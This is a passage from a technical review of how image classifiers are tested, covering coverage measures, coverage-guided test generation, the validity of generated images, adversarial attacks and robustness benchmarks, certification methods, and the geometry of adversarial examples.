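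Using VGG-16 to measure diversity and to identify faults could distort the results, because a suite with widely varying features might reach more clusters of any kind, including ones unrelated to the network's mistakes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested for this by clustering the entire test set, including correctly labelled images, and comparing the number of these clusters in each suite with the number of faults. For two networks and four suite sizes, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.17, and none was significantly positive. They concluded that clustering had not distorted the results.

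This check doesn't fully rule out the problem, because it doesn't test whether geometric diversity would also correlate with the number of clusters among images that aren't errors. A more direct check would be to pick 1,707 test images at random, treat them as the errors and cluster them in the same way. If geometric diversity predicted the number of these false faults equally well, the original correlation would be weak evidence about the network. Clustering the real errors using features from a different network would also help.

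The correlation of diversity with faults but not with errors is also unexplained. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of mislabelled images and either diversity or coverage. They suspected that many similar errors, which count as a single fault, had hidden the relationship. This is plausible for suites of 1,000 images, where about 171 errors would fall into about 112 clusters if all clusters were equally common. In a suite of 100, however, 17 errors would fall into about 16 clusters, so counting faults would be almost the same as counting errors. Clusters of unequal size would make the two counts differ more, but it is unclear whether they would differ enough to explain the result.

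The results are also surprisingly consistent. With 60 suites, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.13 in either direction. If the true correlation were 0.31 in every setting, about a third of the 30 results should have missed statistical significance, but none did. Networks tested on the same suites would tend to give similar results, which could explain part of the consistency. A replication by another group would still be useful.

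### Coverage inside the network on natural images

Chen and colleagues used far more suites than Aghababaeyan and colleagues, but counted errors rather than faults. They studied six image classifiers, two networks that steer cars and one that recognises speech. For each network, they drew 500 suites of 100 natural inputs, 500 of 500 and 500 of 1,000. They calculated the same seven coverage measures, leaving out distance-based surprise coverage for the steering networks because it can't be used for steering.

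That left 61 combinations of measure and network. With 1,000 inputs per suite, 45 showed no significant correlation with the share of errors, 13 showed a weak positive one and three showed a negative one. None of the correlations was above about 0.20. With 500 suites, even a correlation of 0.09 is statistically significant, so the study could have detected a small effect.

Chen and colleagues suggest that no correlation appears in natural suites because they contain too few errors and the number varies little between suites. That could be true of their MNIST network, which is 98.68% accurate and so makes only about 13 errors per 1,000 images. But one of their ImageNet networks is 64.73% accurate, so a suite of 1,000 images contains about 350 errors. For that network, the highest correlation between any coverage measure and the number of errors was still only 0.19.

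However, random suites of equal size tend to have similar coverage, so studies like this provide little evidence about suites with unusually high coverage. To find out whether those suites reveal more errors, testers have to build them deliberately and compare them with random ones.

### Why adversarial images made these measures look effective

Chen and colleagues also made suites that mixed natural and adversarial images in random proportions. The adversarial images come from the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image by a set amount in the direction that increases the network's loss. The table shows the correlations between coverage and the share of errors in suites of 1,000 images for their MNIST network.

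| Measure | Natural images only | Natural and adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Neuron coverage | −0.07 | 0.13 |

A test suite with more adversarial images has more errors because someone altered those images to cause errors. Any coverage measure that responds to the alterations will therefore correlate with the error rate, even if it can't distinguish natural images that the network misclassifies from those it classifies correctly.

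The correlation also depends on the attack. For a CIFAR-10 network, strong-activation coverage had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of adversarial images from the fast gradient sign method, but no more than 0.14 for three other attacks. Chen and colleagues explain that the fast gradient sign method, unlike the other three, isn't designed to keep the change to the image as small as possible, so its images are more likely to push neurons beyond their usual range.

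Small changes to the settings, such as the upper bound in surprise coverage, can matter even more. When Chen and colleagues lowered this bound to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth of the images, the likelihood-based measure's correlation with the share of adversarial images fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on MNIST and from 0.71 to −0.86 on the CIFAR-10 network. A tester who didn't know the right bound in advance could draw the opposite conclusion from the same images.

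Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples occur throughout the cells of neuron measures, which may be another reason early results looked good. A program that alters images both to reach new cells and to fool the network is likely to find errors in whichever cells it reaches. Coverage and errors then rise together, but a search that ignored coverage might find just as many errors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a positive correlation when adversarial inputs were present but no significant correlation with natural inputs alone.

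The 2025 results for latent space class dispersion have a similar weakness, because Vekariya and colleagues obtained their higher scores on images they had altered until the classifier failed.

### Building suites and ranking images

Byun and colleagues tested coverage as a way of choosing images. They compared manifold combination coverage, which divides an autoencoder's latent space into cells, with several measures based on the network's internals. They used nine networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and driving images, and judged the resulting test suites partly by how well they triggered failures.

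Test suites based on manifold combination coverage found failures about as well as those based on the internal measures, and were closer to the expected mix of images. How well each measure worked depended strongly on the dataset, network and settings, so a measure that works well on digits may not work well on driving images.

Prioritisation, which means ranking images by how likely they are to reveal a failure, made a more noticeable difference. One way to do this is to start with images for which the network's two highest class probabilities are close together. Byun and colleagues found that prioritisation clearly improved the suites they built with coverage measures. This fits Hamlet and Taylor's argument that extra tests are most useful where the tester already suspects a problem.

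Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*, studied 11 measures, six datasets and nine networks. They also found that ranking natural images by some measures could help testers find those that the network mislabels. The useful measures were surprise scores and the two that detect activations outside the training range, boundary and strong-activation coverage.

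This is compatible with the weak correlations for the same measures, because ranking images is different from scoring a suite. Suppose a tester divides surprise scores into ten buckets, and the error rate rises evenly from 1% in the least surprising bucket to 19% in the most surprising. A suite with one image from each bucket has 100% surprise coverage and contains one error on average. A suite with five images from each of the top two buckets has 20% coverage but contains 1.8 errors on average. The scores are useful here, but maximising coverage wastes some of their information because it requires images from buckets with few errors.

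Wang and colleagues also report that neuron path coverage, which follows the neurons that contribute most to a decision, correlates strongly with the diversity of a test suite. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation with diversity for the coverage measures they tested, which did not include path coverage. Since geometric diversity correlates with faults, path coverage might too.

Even if path coverage correlates with geometric diversity, and geometric diversity correlates with faults, path coverage doesn't necessarily correlate with faults. Suppose the first correlation were 0.8 and the second 0.31. The correlation between path coverage and faults could then be anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.82. Only measuring both directly on test suites of equal size could show the actual value.

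### Fitting the relation for each network

The correlation between coverage and errors can even change sign from one network to another. When Chen and colleagues mixed in images made with the fast gradient sign method, likelihood-based surprise coverage had a correlation of 0.91 with errors on MNIST but −0.19 on CIFAR-100. A coverage score of 70% that is reassuring for one network could therefore be meaningless for another.

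TEASMA, a method for judging whether a test suite is adequate, fits a relation between an adequacy score, such as a coverage measure, and fault detection separately for each model. To fit the relation, a tester needs suites whose fault detection rates are already known. If suites with 60% coverage have usually detected about half of the known faults, the tester can predict that a new suite with 60% coverage will also detect about half.

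This kind of prediction is easier to use than a bare percentage, but suite size can distort it too. If the 187 clusters for the CIFAR-10 network are equally common, the number of images alone predicts about 16 faults for a suite of 100 and 112 for a suite of 1,000. A relation fitted to suites of many sizes could therefore look accurate even if coverage did not improve the prediction. The tester should check whether the relation predicts faults better than the number of images does, or test it on suites of the same size.

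The relation also applies only to images like those used to fit it. A relation fitted to daytime photographs could badly overestimate how many faults a suite would reveal in photographs taken at night. Retraining changes the network's mistakes, so the tester would then have to estimate the faults and fit the relation again.

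## Generating images for regions the tests have missed

A coverage score can show that a test suite has no photographs of foxes in fog, but capturing some on camera may take months. Test generators are programs that make new images, usually by altering existing ones. Many use coverage to choose which images to keep.

### The coverage-guided loop

The usual procedure is a form of fuzzing, a way of testing ordinary software with large numbers of slightly altered inputs. For an image classifier, it has five steps:

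1. Choose a seed, normally an image that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Alter it, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening it.
3. Run the altered image through the classifier and update the coverage score.
4. If the score has risen, add the image to the test suite and to the pool of seeds. If not, discard it.
5. Compare the classifier's label with the expected one, record any difference as an error, and start again until the time runs out.

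Because successful images become seeds, small alterations build up. After five rounds, an image may differ from the original photograph by two rotations, a blur, a crop and a change of colour. This helps it reach new cells but also makes it more likely to be unrecognisable to people.

Some generators calculate how to change an image instead of changing it at random. DeepXplore, the 2017 tool that introduced neuron coverage, adjusts the pixels to activate more neurons and to make several networks disagree.

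### Expected labels and false errors

Nobody has labelled the new images, so the tester needs a rule for deciding when the classifier is wrong. The most common rule is that an altered image keeps its seed's label. This rule fails when the alteration changes the correct label. If a generator rotates a 6 until it looks like a 9, the tester will record an error when the classifier correctly returns "9" and miss the error when it returns "6".

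Testers can work without labels by running each image through two networks and recording an error whenever the two disagree. If they disagree on a valid image, at least one must be wrong, but it may not be the one under test. Suppose the tested classifier mislabels 4% of the altered images, the other network mislabels 8%, and they never fail on the same image. They then disagree on 12% of the images, and two thirds of those disagreements are the other network's errors. If both networks make the same mistake, the tester misses it.

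Both rules also report false errors on invalid images, which have no correct label.

### What happens when a generator pursues neuron coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better test suites. They started with suites of 100 images, with equal numbers from each class, and altered the images with two standard attack programs. They modified the attacks to activate inactive neurons, by adding a term that rewards even activation across a layer. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they made 2,095 suites for eight networks, of which six were classifiers and two steer cars.

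They then correlated neuron coverage with three properties of the suites. For errors, this gave 64 correlations, one for each combination of network, attack and activation threshold. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that cause errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
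| Evenness of the predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

They measured naturalness with two automatic scores that other researchers use to rate generated images. The last row is about bias. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushed images towards those classes, which the classifier then predicted too often.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer detected defects. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that higher coverage makes images less natural, because 23 of the correlations between coverage and errors were positive and most were weak. It is safer to conclude that neuron coverage is an unreliable guide to errors.

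Adding a coverage term made the attacks less effective. On average, they caused errors on 65% of images without the term, 53% with a small weight on it and 35% with the largest weight. A search with two goals usually makes less progress on each, so these results don't show that activating more neurons prevents errors. A generator that pursues both coverage and errors has the same conflict between its goals.

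These results also come from heavily altered images. One of the attacks could change each pixel by 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about three to ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255.

### How many generated images are valid

Two years before proposing input distribution coverage, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa checked the images that three generators produced for testing eight classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers (*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, 2021). They counted an image as invalid if a variational autoencoder trained on the same digits gave it a low probability. On average, 42% of the images were invalid.

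The share of invalid images depended heavily on the type of alteration. For handwritten digits, more than 90% of DeepXplore's images were invalid when it covered part of the image with a patch, but less than 1% were invalid when it used its "blackout" effect, which alters small random squares. A generator called DeepConcolic produced no valid images.

Invalid images can still raise coverage. In a network with 52 neurons, 100 valid images from DeepXplore covered 36 neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 42. Across all the networks, generators and measures, invalid images covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid images to compare. Even so, a generator that keeps any image that raises coverage will keep many that aren't digits.

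The simplest remedy is to discard invalid images after generating them. Dola and colleagues instead added the autoencoder's probability to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises, which steers the search towards valid images. From the same seeds, this produced 5.6 times as many valid handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. The average time to make a valid image fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes, and the valid images covered at least as many neurons as before.

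However, the same autoencoder guided the search and checked the results. A search that maximises a score can find images that score well without looking like digits, and nobody checked the images. The rejection rate also depends on which model does the checking. When Dola and colleagues checked images from DLFuzz, a generator that adds noise, the autoencoder rejected 36% to 46% of those made for three of the handwritten-digit classifiers and less than 1% of those made for the fourth. A different generative model rejected all of them.

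In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to judge images from five generators. Two automatic checks, both using autoencoders, accepted 84% of the images, compared with 58% in the earlier study. The rate was probably higher partly because three of the five generators altered a compact description of the image, such as the curves that make up a digit, instead of its pixels.

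The automatic checks agreed with people 78% of the time, but if most images are valid, a check that accepts everything will also agree with people most of the time. The checks had trouble with complex photographs and with simple images that looked unlike the training data but were still recognisable to people. Testers often hope to generate those unfamiliar images. Riccio and Tonella also found that valid images did not always keep their seed's label, so checking validity alone doesn't remove every false error.

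### Covering the classifier's outputs

*Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2024) describes a generator called CoDoFuzz. It follows the same loop but defines its cells by the classifier's output, so the tester doesn't need access to the neurons. Each cell combines a predicted class with a range of probabilities. With ten ranges, a picture of a ship that the classifier labels "truck" with a probability of 0.689 falls in the "truck" cell for probabilities from 0.6 to 0.7.

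Gupta and colleagues compared this coverage measure with ten others, using the same loop, seeds and alterations. For a CIFAR-10 network, CoDoFuzz collected 2,496 misclassified images. The best alternative, which groups similar activations into clusters, collected 1,756, and neuron coverage collected only 62. With ten classes there are 90 possible types of error, such as a cat labelled "dog". CoDoFuzz found 83 of them and the clustering measure found 84, so CoDoFuzz's extra errors did not cover more types. On ImageNet, CoDoFuzz did better on both counts, with 5,206 errors against 3,143 and 1,660 types against 1,119.

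These are raw error counts from suites of different sizes. Neuron coverage levels off early, so the loop soon stops accepting images and the suite stays too small to contain many errors. Gupta and colleagues also didn't include a loop that ignores coverage. The closest substitute is the loop guided by top-k pattern coverage, which accepts almost every image when the network is large. It collected 856 errors on CIFAR-10, about a third as many as CoDoFuzz.

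CoDoFuzz's settings may explain why it did so well. For CIFAR-10 it used 100 ranges per class and kept at most ten images per cell, so the whole suite could contain at most 100 images with a predicted probability of 99% or more, although the classifier is very confident about most ordinary photographs. Once those cells are full, the loop mainly keeps images the classifier is unsure about and alters them further. This resembles prioritisation, which also improved test suites of natural images, so the advantage may come more from selecting uncertain images than from covering every cell.

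### Filling empty cells in a latent space

An autoencoder's decoder can turn any point in its latent space into an image, so a tester can choose a cell of that space that has no test images and generate one for it, instead of altering seed images until one lands there. Covering combinations of features this way takes far fewer images than random sampling.

CIT4DNN, which Dola, McDaniel, Dwyer and Soffa published in 2024, generates images by dividing the latent space into intervals and choosing points that together cover every combination of t dimensions. It is designed to produce inputs that are varied and rare, where rare inputs are those far from the centre of the latent space.

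LATTE, the 2026 method from *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, searches around existing images instead. It encodes one of these images, the seed, along with an "anchor", an image from a different class, and moves the seed's code part of the way towards the anchor's. It then replaces the result with the nearest entries in a fixed list of codes and decodes these into a new image. By default it moves three tenths of the way, so a seed showing an 8 might become an 8 with some features of a 9.

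The paper compares LATTE with CIT4DNN and SINVAD, an older method that makes random changes to latent codes. Each method generated 10,000 images, and the experimenters counted those on which two networks disagreed:

| Images | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
| Clothing | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| House numbers | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

The two handwritten-digit networks are 99.04% and 98.67% accurate on ordinary test images, so they can disagree on at most about 2.3% of them. They disagreed on 7.2% of CIT4DNN's images and 27.6% of LATTE's. But LATTE is designed to move images towards another class, and a digit between an 8 and a 9 may have no clear label even for people. The experimenters didn't have people check the images, so it is unknown how many of the 2,756 disagreements are errors. CIT4DNN's lower rate doesn't show that it worked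 badly, because it is designed to cover combinations of features, not to cause disagreements.

In *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) present a proof that a generator that puts all classes in one latent space has to sacrifice either validity or diversity on real photographs, even if it works on handwritten digits. If each class of photographs lies on its own surface, the shared latent space must also include the gaps between these surfaces, where there are no real photographs. Their own generator, DeepWalk, learns the surfaces and moves along them, for example from a standing Border Collie to one lying down. LATTE's path from one class to another may cross the gaps that DeepWalk is designed to avoid.

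### When "failure" means only a changed prediction

In LATTE's experiments with a single network, a generated image counts as a failure if the network labels it differently from its seed image. According to the paper, these failures are signs of unstable decisions and not necessarily errors. Starting from 100 correctly labelled seeds, LATTE found 5,513 failures in a CIFAR-10 network. Mimicry, which searches for images on the border between classes, found 4,287, and SINVAD found 684. Each method used its own image generator, so the differences may come from the generators as well as from the search.

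Instead of human checks, the paper uses a measure of how far an altered image has drifted from its seed, based on features from another network. LATTE had the lowest drift on all three collections tested. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.10, compared with 0.12 for SINVAD and 0.14 for Mimicry. Low drift makes a change of class less likely but doesn't rule it out, since one extra stroke can turn a 3 into an 8. Drift and failures rise together. Moving handwritten digits halfway towards the anchor instead of three tenths of the way raised the drift from about 0.11 to 0.29.

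*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) presents BayesWarp, which uses the same definition of failure. BayesWarp finds the parts of an image that most affect the classifier's prediction and alters only those. After each attempt, it updates a statistical model of which changes are likely to cause a failure, then tries one that looks promising or whose effect is uncertain. It makes a fixed number of attempts per seed.

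On one handwritten-digit network, the best version of BayesWarp found 3,829 failures, while two generators guided by neuron coverage, ADAPT and SUNTest, found 1,544 and 1,648 with the same number of attempts. On an ImageNet network, BayesWarp found 6,150 and ADAPT found 3,937. This is further evidence that neuron coverage is a poor guide when searching for images that change predictions. The counts don't establish that BayesWarp finds more true errors, because its search directly rewards changes in prediction and the experimenters used automatic similarity scores instead of human judges.

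### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

Two other kinds of generative model often produce sharper images than autoencoders. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones, so that each improves the other. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into an image by removing the noise step by step, often guided by a written description.

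*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared all three on five classification tasks with the same search method. The search creates a population of slightly different latent codes and scores the image generated from each one. The score is the probability of the expected class minus the highest probability of any wrong class. If the expected class is "fox", an image with 0.7 for "fox" and 0.2 for "dog" scores 0.5. A negative score means the classifier has changed its label. The search keeps the lowest-scoring codes, combines and alters them, and stops at the first negative score.

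A group of 364 people judged the generated images. Autoencoders and GANs worked well for handwritten digits and house numbers, but diffusion models did better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, producing up to 80% more valid images that kept their label. For simple images, the extra resources needed to train a diffusion model may not be worthwhile.

The autoencoders started from real test images, while the GANs and diffusion models started from random codes, so the comparison isn't only between types of model. For the GANs and diffusion models, the expected label is the class that the tester requested. If a tester requests a fox and the diffusion model produces a dog, a classifier that returns "dog" is right, even though this doesn't match the expected label.

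Human judges also took part in a 2026 study of GANs. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested truncation, which pulls a latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged, and ψ = 0.6 moves it 40% of the way to the average. Codes near the average tend to produce images that look more realistic but also more alike. The experimenters mixed each code with one from a rival class, looked for the smallest amount of mixing that changed the classifier's label, and continued until they had 25 images that passed automatic checks. An adaptive version chose ψ separately for each seed.

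Two people who didn't know how the images had been made then judged whether each one was a valid example of its original class. If they accepted an image, the classifier's new label was a true error. Diversity in the table is the average perceptual distance between the accepted images.

| Images | ψ | Seeds tried | True errors among 25 images | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 504 | 11 | 0.194 |
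| Handwritten digits | 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 0.152 |
| Handwritten digits | Adaptive | 161 | 15 | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 275 | 13 | 0.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 158 | 17 | 0.383 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 255 | 13 | 0.421 |

Moderate truncation gave more true errors but less variety. The adaptive version saved many seeds on handwritten digits but hardly any on CIFAR-10. With only 25 images per setting, the difference between 13 and 17 could easily be due to chance. The gain on digits is for the best of six values of ψ.

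The share of false errors matters more when reading error counts from other generators. Without truncation, 14 of the 25 apparent errors on handwritten digits and 12 of the 25 on CIFAR-10 were false, even after automatic screening. On clothing, only two of 25 were false, so a tester can't apply the same correction to every dataset.

### From generated images to distinct faults

Suppose a tester alters each of 50 wildlife photographs in 20 ways, producing 1,000 new images. The classifier gives 300 of them a different label from the original photograph's, and people inspect all 300.

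They can't recognise the animal in 90 images, which leaves 210 valid ones. In 160 of these, the animal still looks like the species in the seed, so the classifier is wrong. In the other 50, it looks like a different species. The classifier names that species correctly in 40 of them and names a third species in the other 10, which brings the total to 170 true errors. Many of these are versions of the same few photographs, and clustering puts them into nine groups.

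| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Generated images | 1,000 |
| Apparent errors | 300 |
| Valid images among the apparent errors | 210 |
| True errors | 170 |
| Estimated faults | 9 |

The tester should also inspect a random sample of the 700 images whose label didn't change. If the animal has become another species in two of 70 sampled images, the classifier has missed both changes, which suggests about 20 more errors among the 700.

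People have looked at 370 images to find nine faults. If the classifier mislabels 0.3% of ordinary photographs, labelling 370 of those would reveal only about one error. But the CIFAR-10 network mislabels about 17% of test images, so 370 ordinary images would contain about 63 errors. Those errors would belong to about 54 of its 187 clusters if the clusters were equally common. Generating images is therefore most useful when a classifier's errors are already rare.

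The generator selected the images, so the share of errors among them is not an estimate of the classifier's error rate. The tester could find out which of the nine faults matter by searching the camera's archive for real photographs that resemble each group and labelling them.

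## Searching for adversarial errors around covered images

A test suite can have an image in every cell and still miss adversarial errors, because each image has an enormous number of near-copies in the same cell. For example, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog could be lowered by 8 steps on the 256-level scale, left alone, or raised by 8. Ignoring values too close to 0 or 255 to move that far, this gives 3^3,072 variants, or about 10^1,466, and a person would still see a dog in them.

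Random changes to a correctly labelled image rarely produce adversarial errors. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added random noise to correctly labelled images and to adversarial copies of them, 100 times for each of 125 pairs. The originals mostly kept their correct labels, and the adversarial copies often kept their wrong ones. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial change to move all of the copies out of the region with the wrong label. Adversarial errors therefore fill whole regions near the original image.

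### Following the gradient

Attack programs find these regions by calculating the gradient, which shows how the network's loss would change if each colour value rose slightly. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), works as follows:

1. Start from the photograph or a random point within the allowed limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss.
3. Move every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
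4. Bring any value that has passed the limit back to it, and return to step 2.

This works because thousands of tiny changes add up. Suppose the "dog" score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score reduces the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.017.

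An attack can also miss errors that exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual loss function, which is almost flat where the network is very confident. On one CIFAR-10 network, the computed gradient was zero for nearly every colour value, so PGD had no direction to follow and the network looked robust. Dividing all the network's class scores by a constant, which doesn't change its labels, made the attack work.

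Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed robust models. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%.

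AutoAttack's figures are still upper bounds, because another attack might succeed where all four fail. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built new combinations of attacks and tested them on 13 defended networks. When the change to each colour value was limited, their combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on up to 10 of the 13.

Scionis and colleagues also object to testing at a single limit, because one network can be more robust to small changes and another to larger ones. When they varied the limit, each of the ten ImageNet networks they compared moved at least two places in the ranking. A tester who doesn't know how much an attacker can change should therefore report robust accuracy at several limits.

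### How robust current networks are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results for all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard. One set of tests limits the total distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while the others limit the change to each colour value.

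| Images | Limit on the change | Networks | Average ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 had an ordinary accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Out of 10,000 test images, it mislabeled about 640 without any perturbation, and the attacks found errors near about 1,830 others. This is much better than the ordinary network, which had 94.78% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, but an attacker would still succeed on about a fifth of the images that the robust network labels correctly.

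Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each defended network with an undefended one of the same or a closely related design, and the defended CIFAR-10 networks in the first row were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate. A tester who looks only at attacks could choose a network that makes more mistakes in everyday use.

### Proving that a neighbourhood contains no errors

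Certification replaces the search with a proof that the label stays the same everywhere within some distance of an image. The proof covers every variant within that distance, including those that no attack would generate.

One way to certify an image uses the network's Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how fast the class scores can change. If moving the image by a distance r changes each score by at most L × r, the gap between the top two scores can shrink by at most 2 × L × r. The label is therefore safe within a distance of

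gap / (2L).

With a gap of 0.6 and L = 1, that distance is 0.3. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this approach, points out that when the constant is known, certification takes as little computation as running the network once.

Finding a small enough constant is difficult. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid one, but it is usually far larger than necessary. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each would give 59,049, and the safe distance in the example would fall to about 0.000005. Researchers therefore design networks whose layers keep the constant small.

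Another method, randomized smoothing, works with almost any classifier. The tester adds random noise to the image many times and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common label has probability p, which must be above one half, that label is safe within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The tester can only estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. *RRISE* (2026) reports that earlier work used up to 100,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, which would take over 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time for 50,000 images.

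*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists a third family, relaxation-based methods, but describes the other two as the strongest when the limit is on total distance.

Certified results are still modest. *LipNeXt* (2026) introduces a Lipschitz network that beats earlier ones on every reported measure except certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a total distance of 108/255, or about 0.42, where a 2022 network called AOL does better. AOL labels 71.6% of the test images correctly, and its certified accuracy at that distance is 49.0%. An attacker who can change every value by 8/255 can move an image a total distance of 1.74, about four times as far. The AOL certificate covers changing all 3,072 values by 1/255 each, but not by 2/255.

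The 49.0% and the 75.28% from AutoAttack aren't directly comparable because they are for different networks and limits. For a single network and limit, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the attack-based one. Both figures apply only to the surroundings of the tested images, so a proof about one dog photograph doesn't rule out an error on a different photograph of the same dog.

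### Errors close to almost every point on two spheres

Adversarial errors can be close to most images even when the error rate is extremely low. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using artificial data for which every correct label is known. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to predict which sphere the point is on.

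They trained a network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million more and found no errors. They put its error rate below 1 in 10 million, though the usual 95% bound from 20 million tests is slightly weaker, at 1.5 in 10 million. They then ran a gradient search that could move only along the sphere, so that the correct label never changed. From random points on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart.

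Every point on the sphere is equally likely to arise, so inputs outside the data distribution can't explain these errors. A random test suite misses them because they take up so little of the sphere.

A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its boundary between the two classes is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 axes, and it makes no errors if all 500 coefficients describing the shape are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside that range. At a random point, the effects of the wrong coefficients average out, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 1 in 10^20. But an attacker can move along the worst axes, where the errors don't cancel. When the same network trained on an unlimited supply of new points, all 500 coefficients were in the correct range and there were no adversarial examples.

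Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this data. If it mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this is about 0.10. Doubling the distance would require reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. At 1 in 10 million the limit is 0.23, so the network with errors 0.18 away was already fairly close to the best possible. Sixty networks of three designs also came close to the limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure.

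### Why errors end up nearby in many dimensions

The proof relies on a property called concentration of measure. On an ordinary globe, a polar cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98, on a scale from 0 at the equator to 1 at the pole, so most places are far from it. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, nearly all the surface is close to the equator, and a cap covering 1% of it begins at a height of about 0.10, so a typical point is a short distance from the cap. An older theorem, the isoperimetric inequality, shows that errors covering a given share of the sphere are farthest away on average when they form a cap.

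Gilmer and colleagues found that the result doesn't carry over easily to real images, which don't lie evenly on a sphere. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images, but the average distance from an image to the set was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. Geometry doesn't force this network's errors to be so close, so it should be possible to move them further away without first reducing the ordinary error rate.

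Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for images whose colour values run from 0 to 1. It assumes that the classifier labels every possible image and that the class in question gets no more than half of them. For a random image from that class, the probability that the classifier mislabels it or that an error lies within a total distance ε is at least

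1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution over all possible images. If the class were uniformly distributed, U would be 1, and with ε = 1 the probability would be at least 99.97%.

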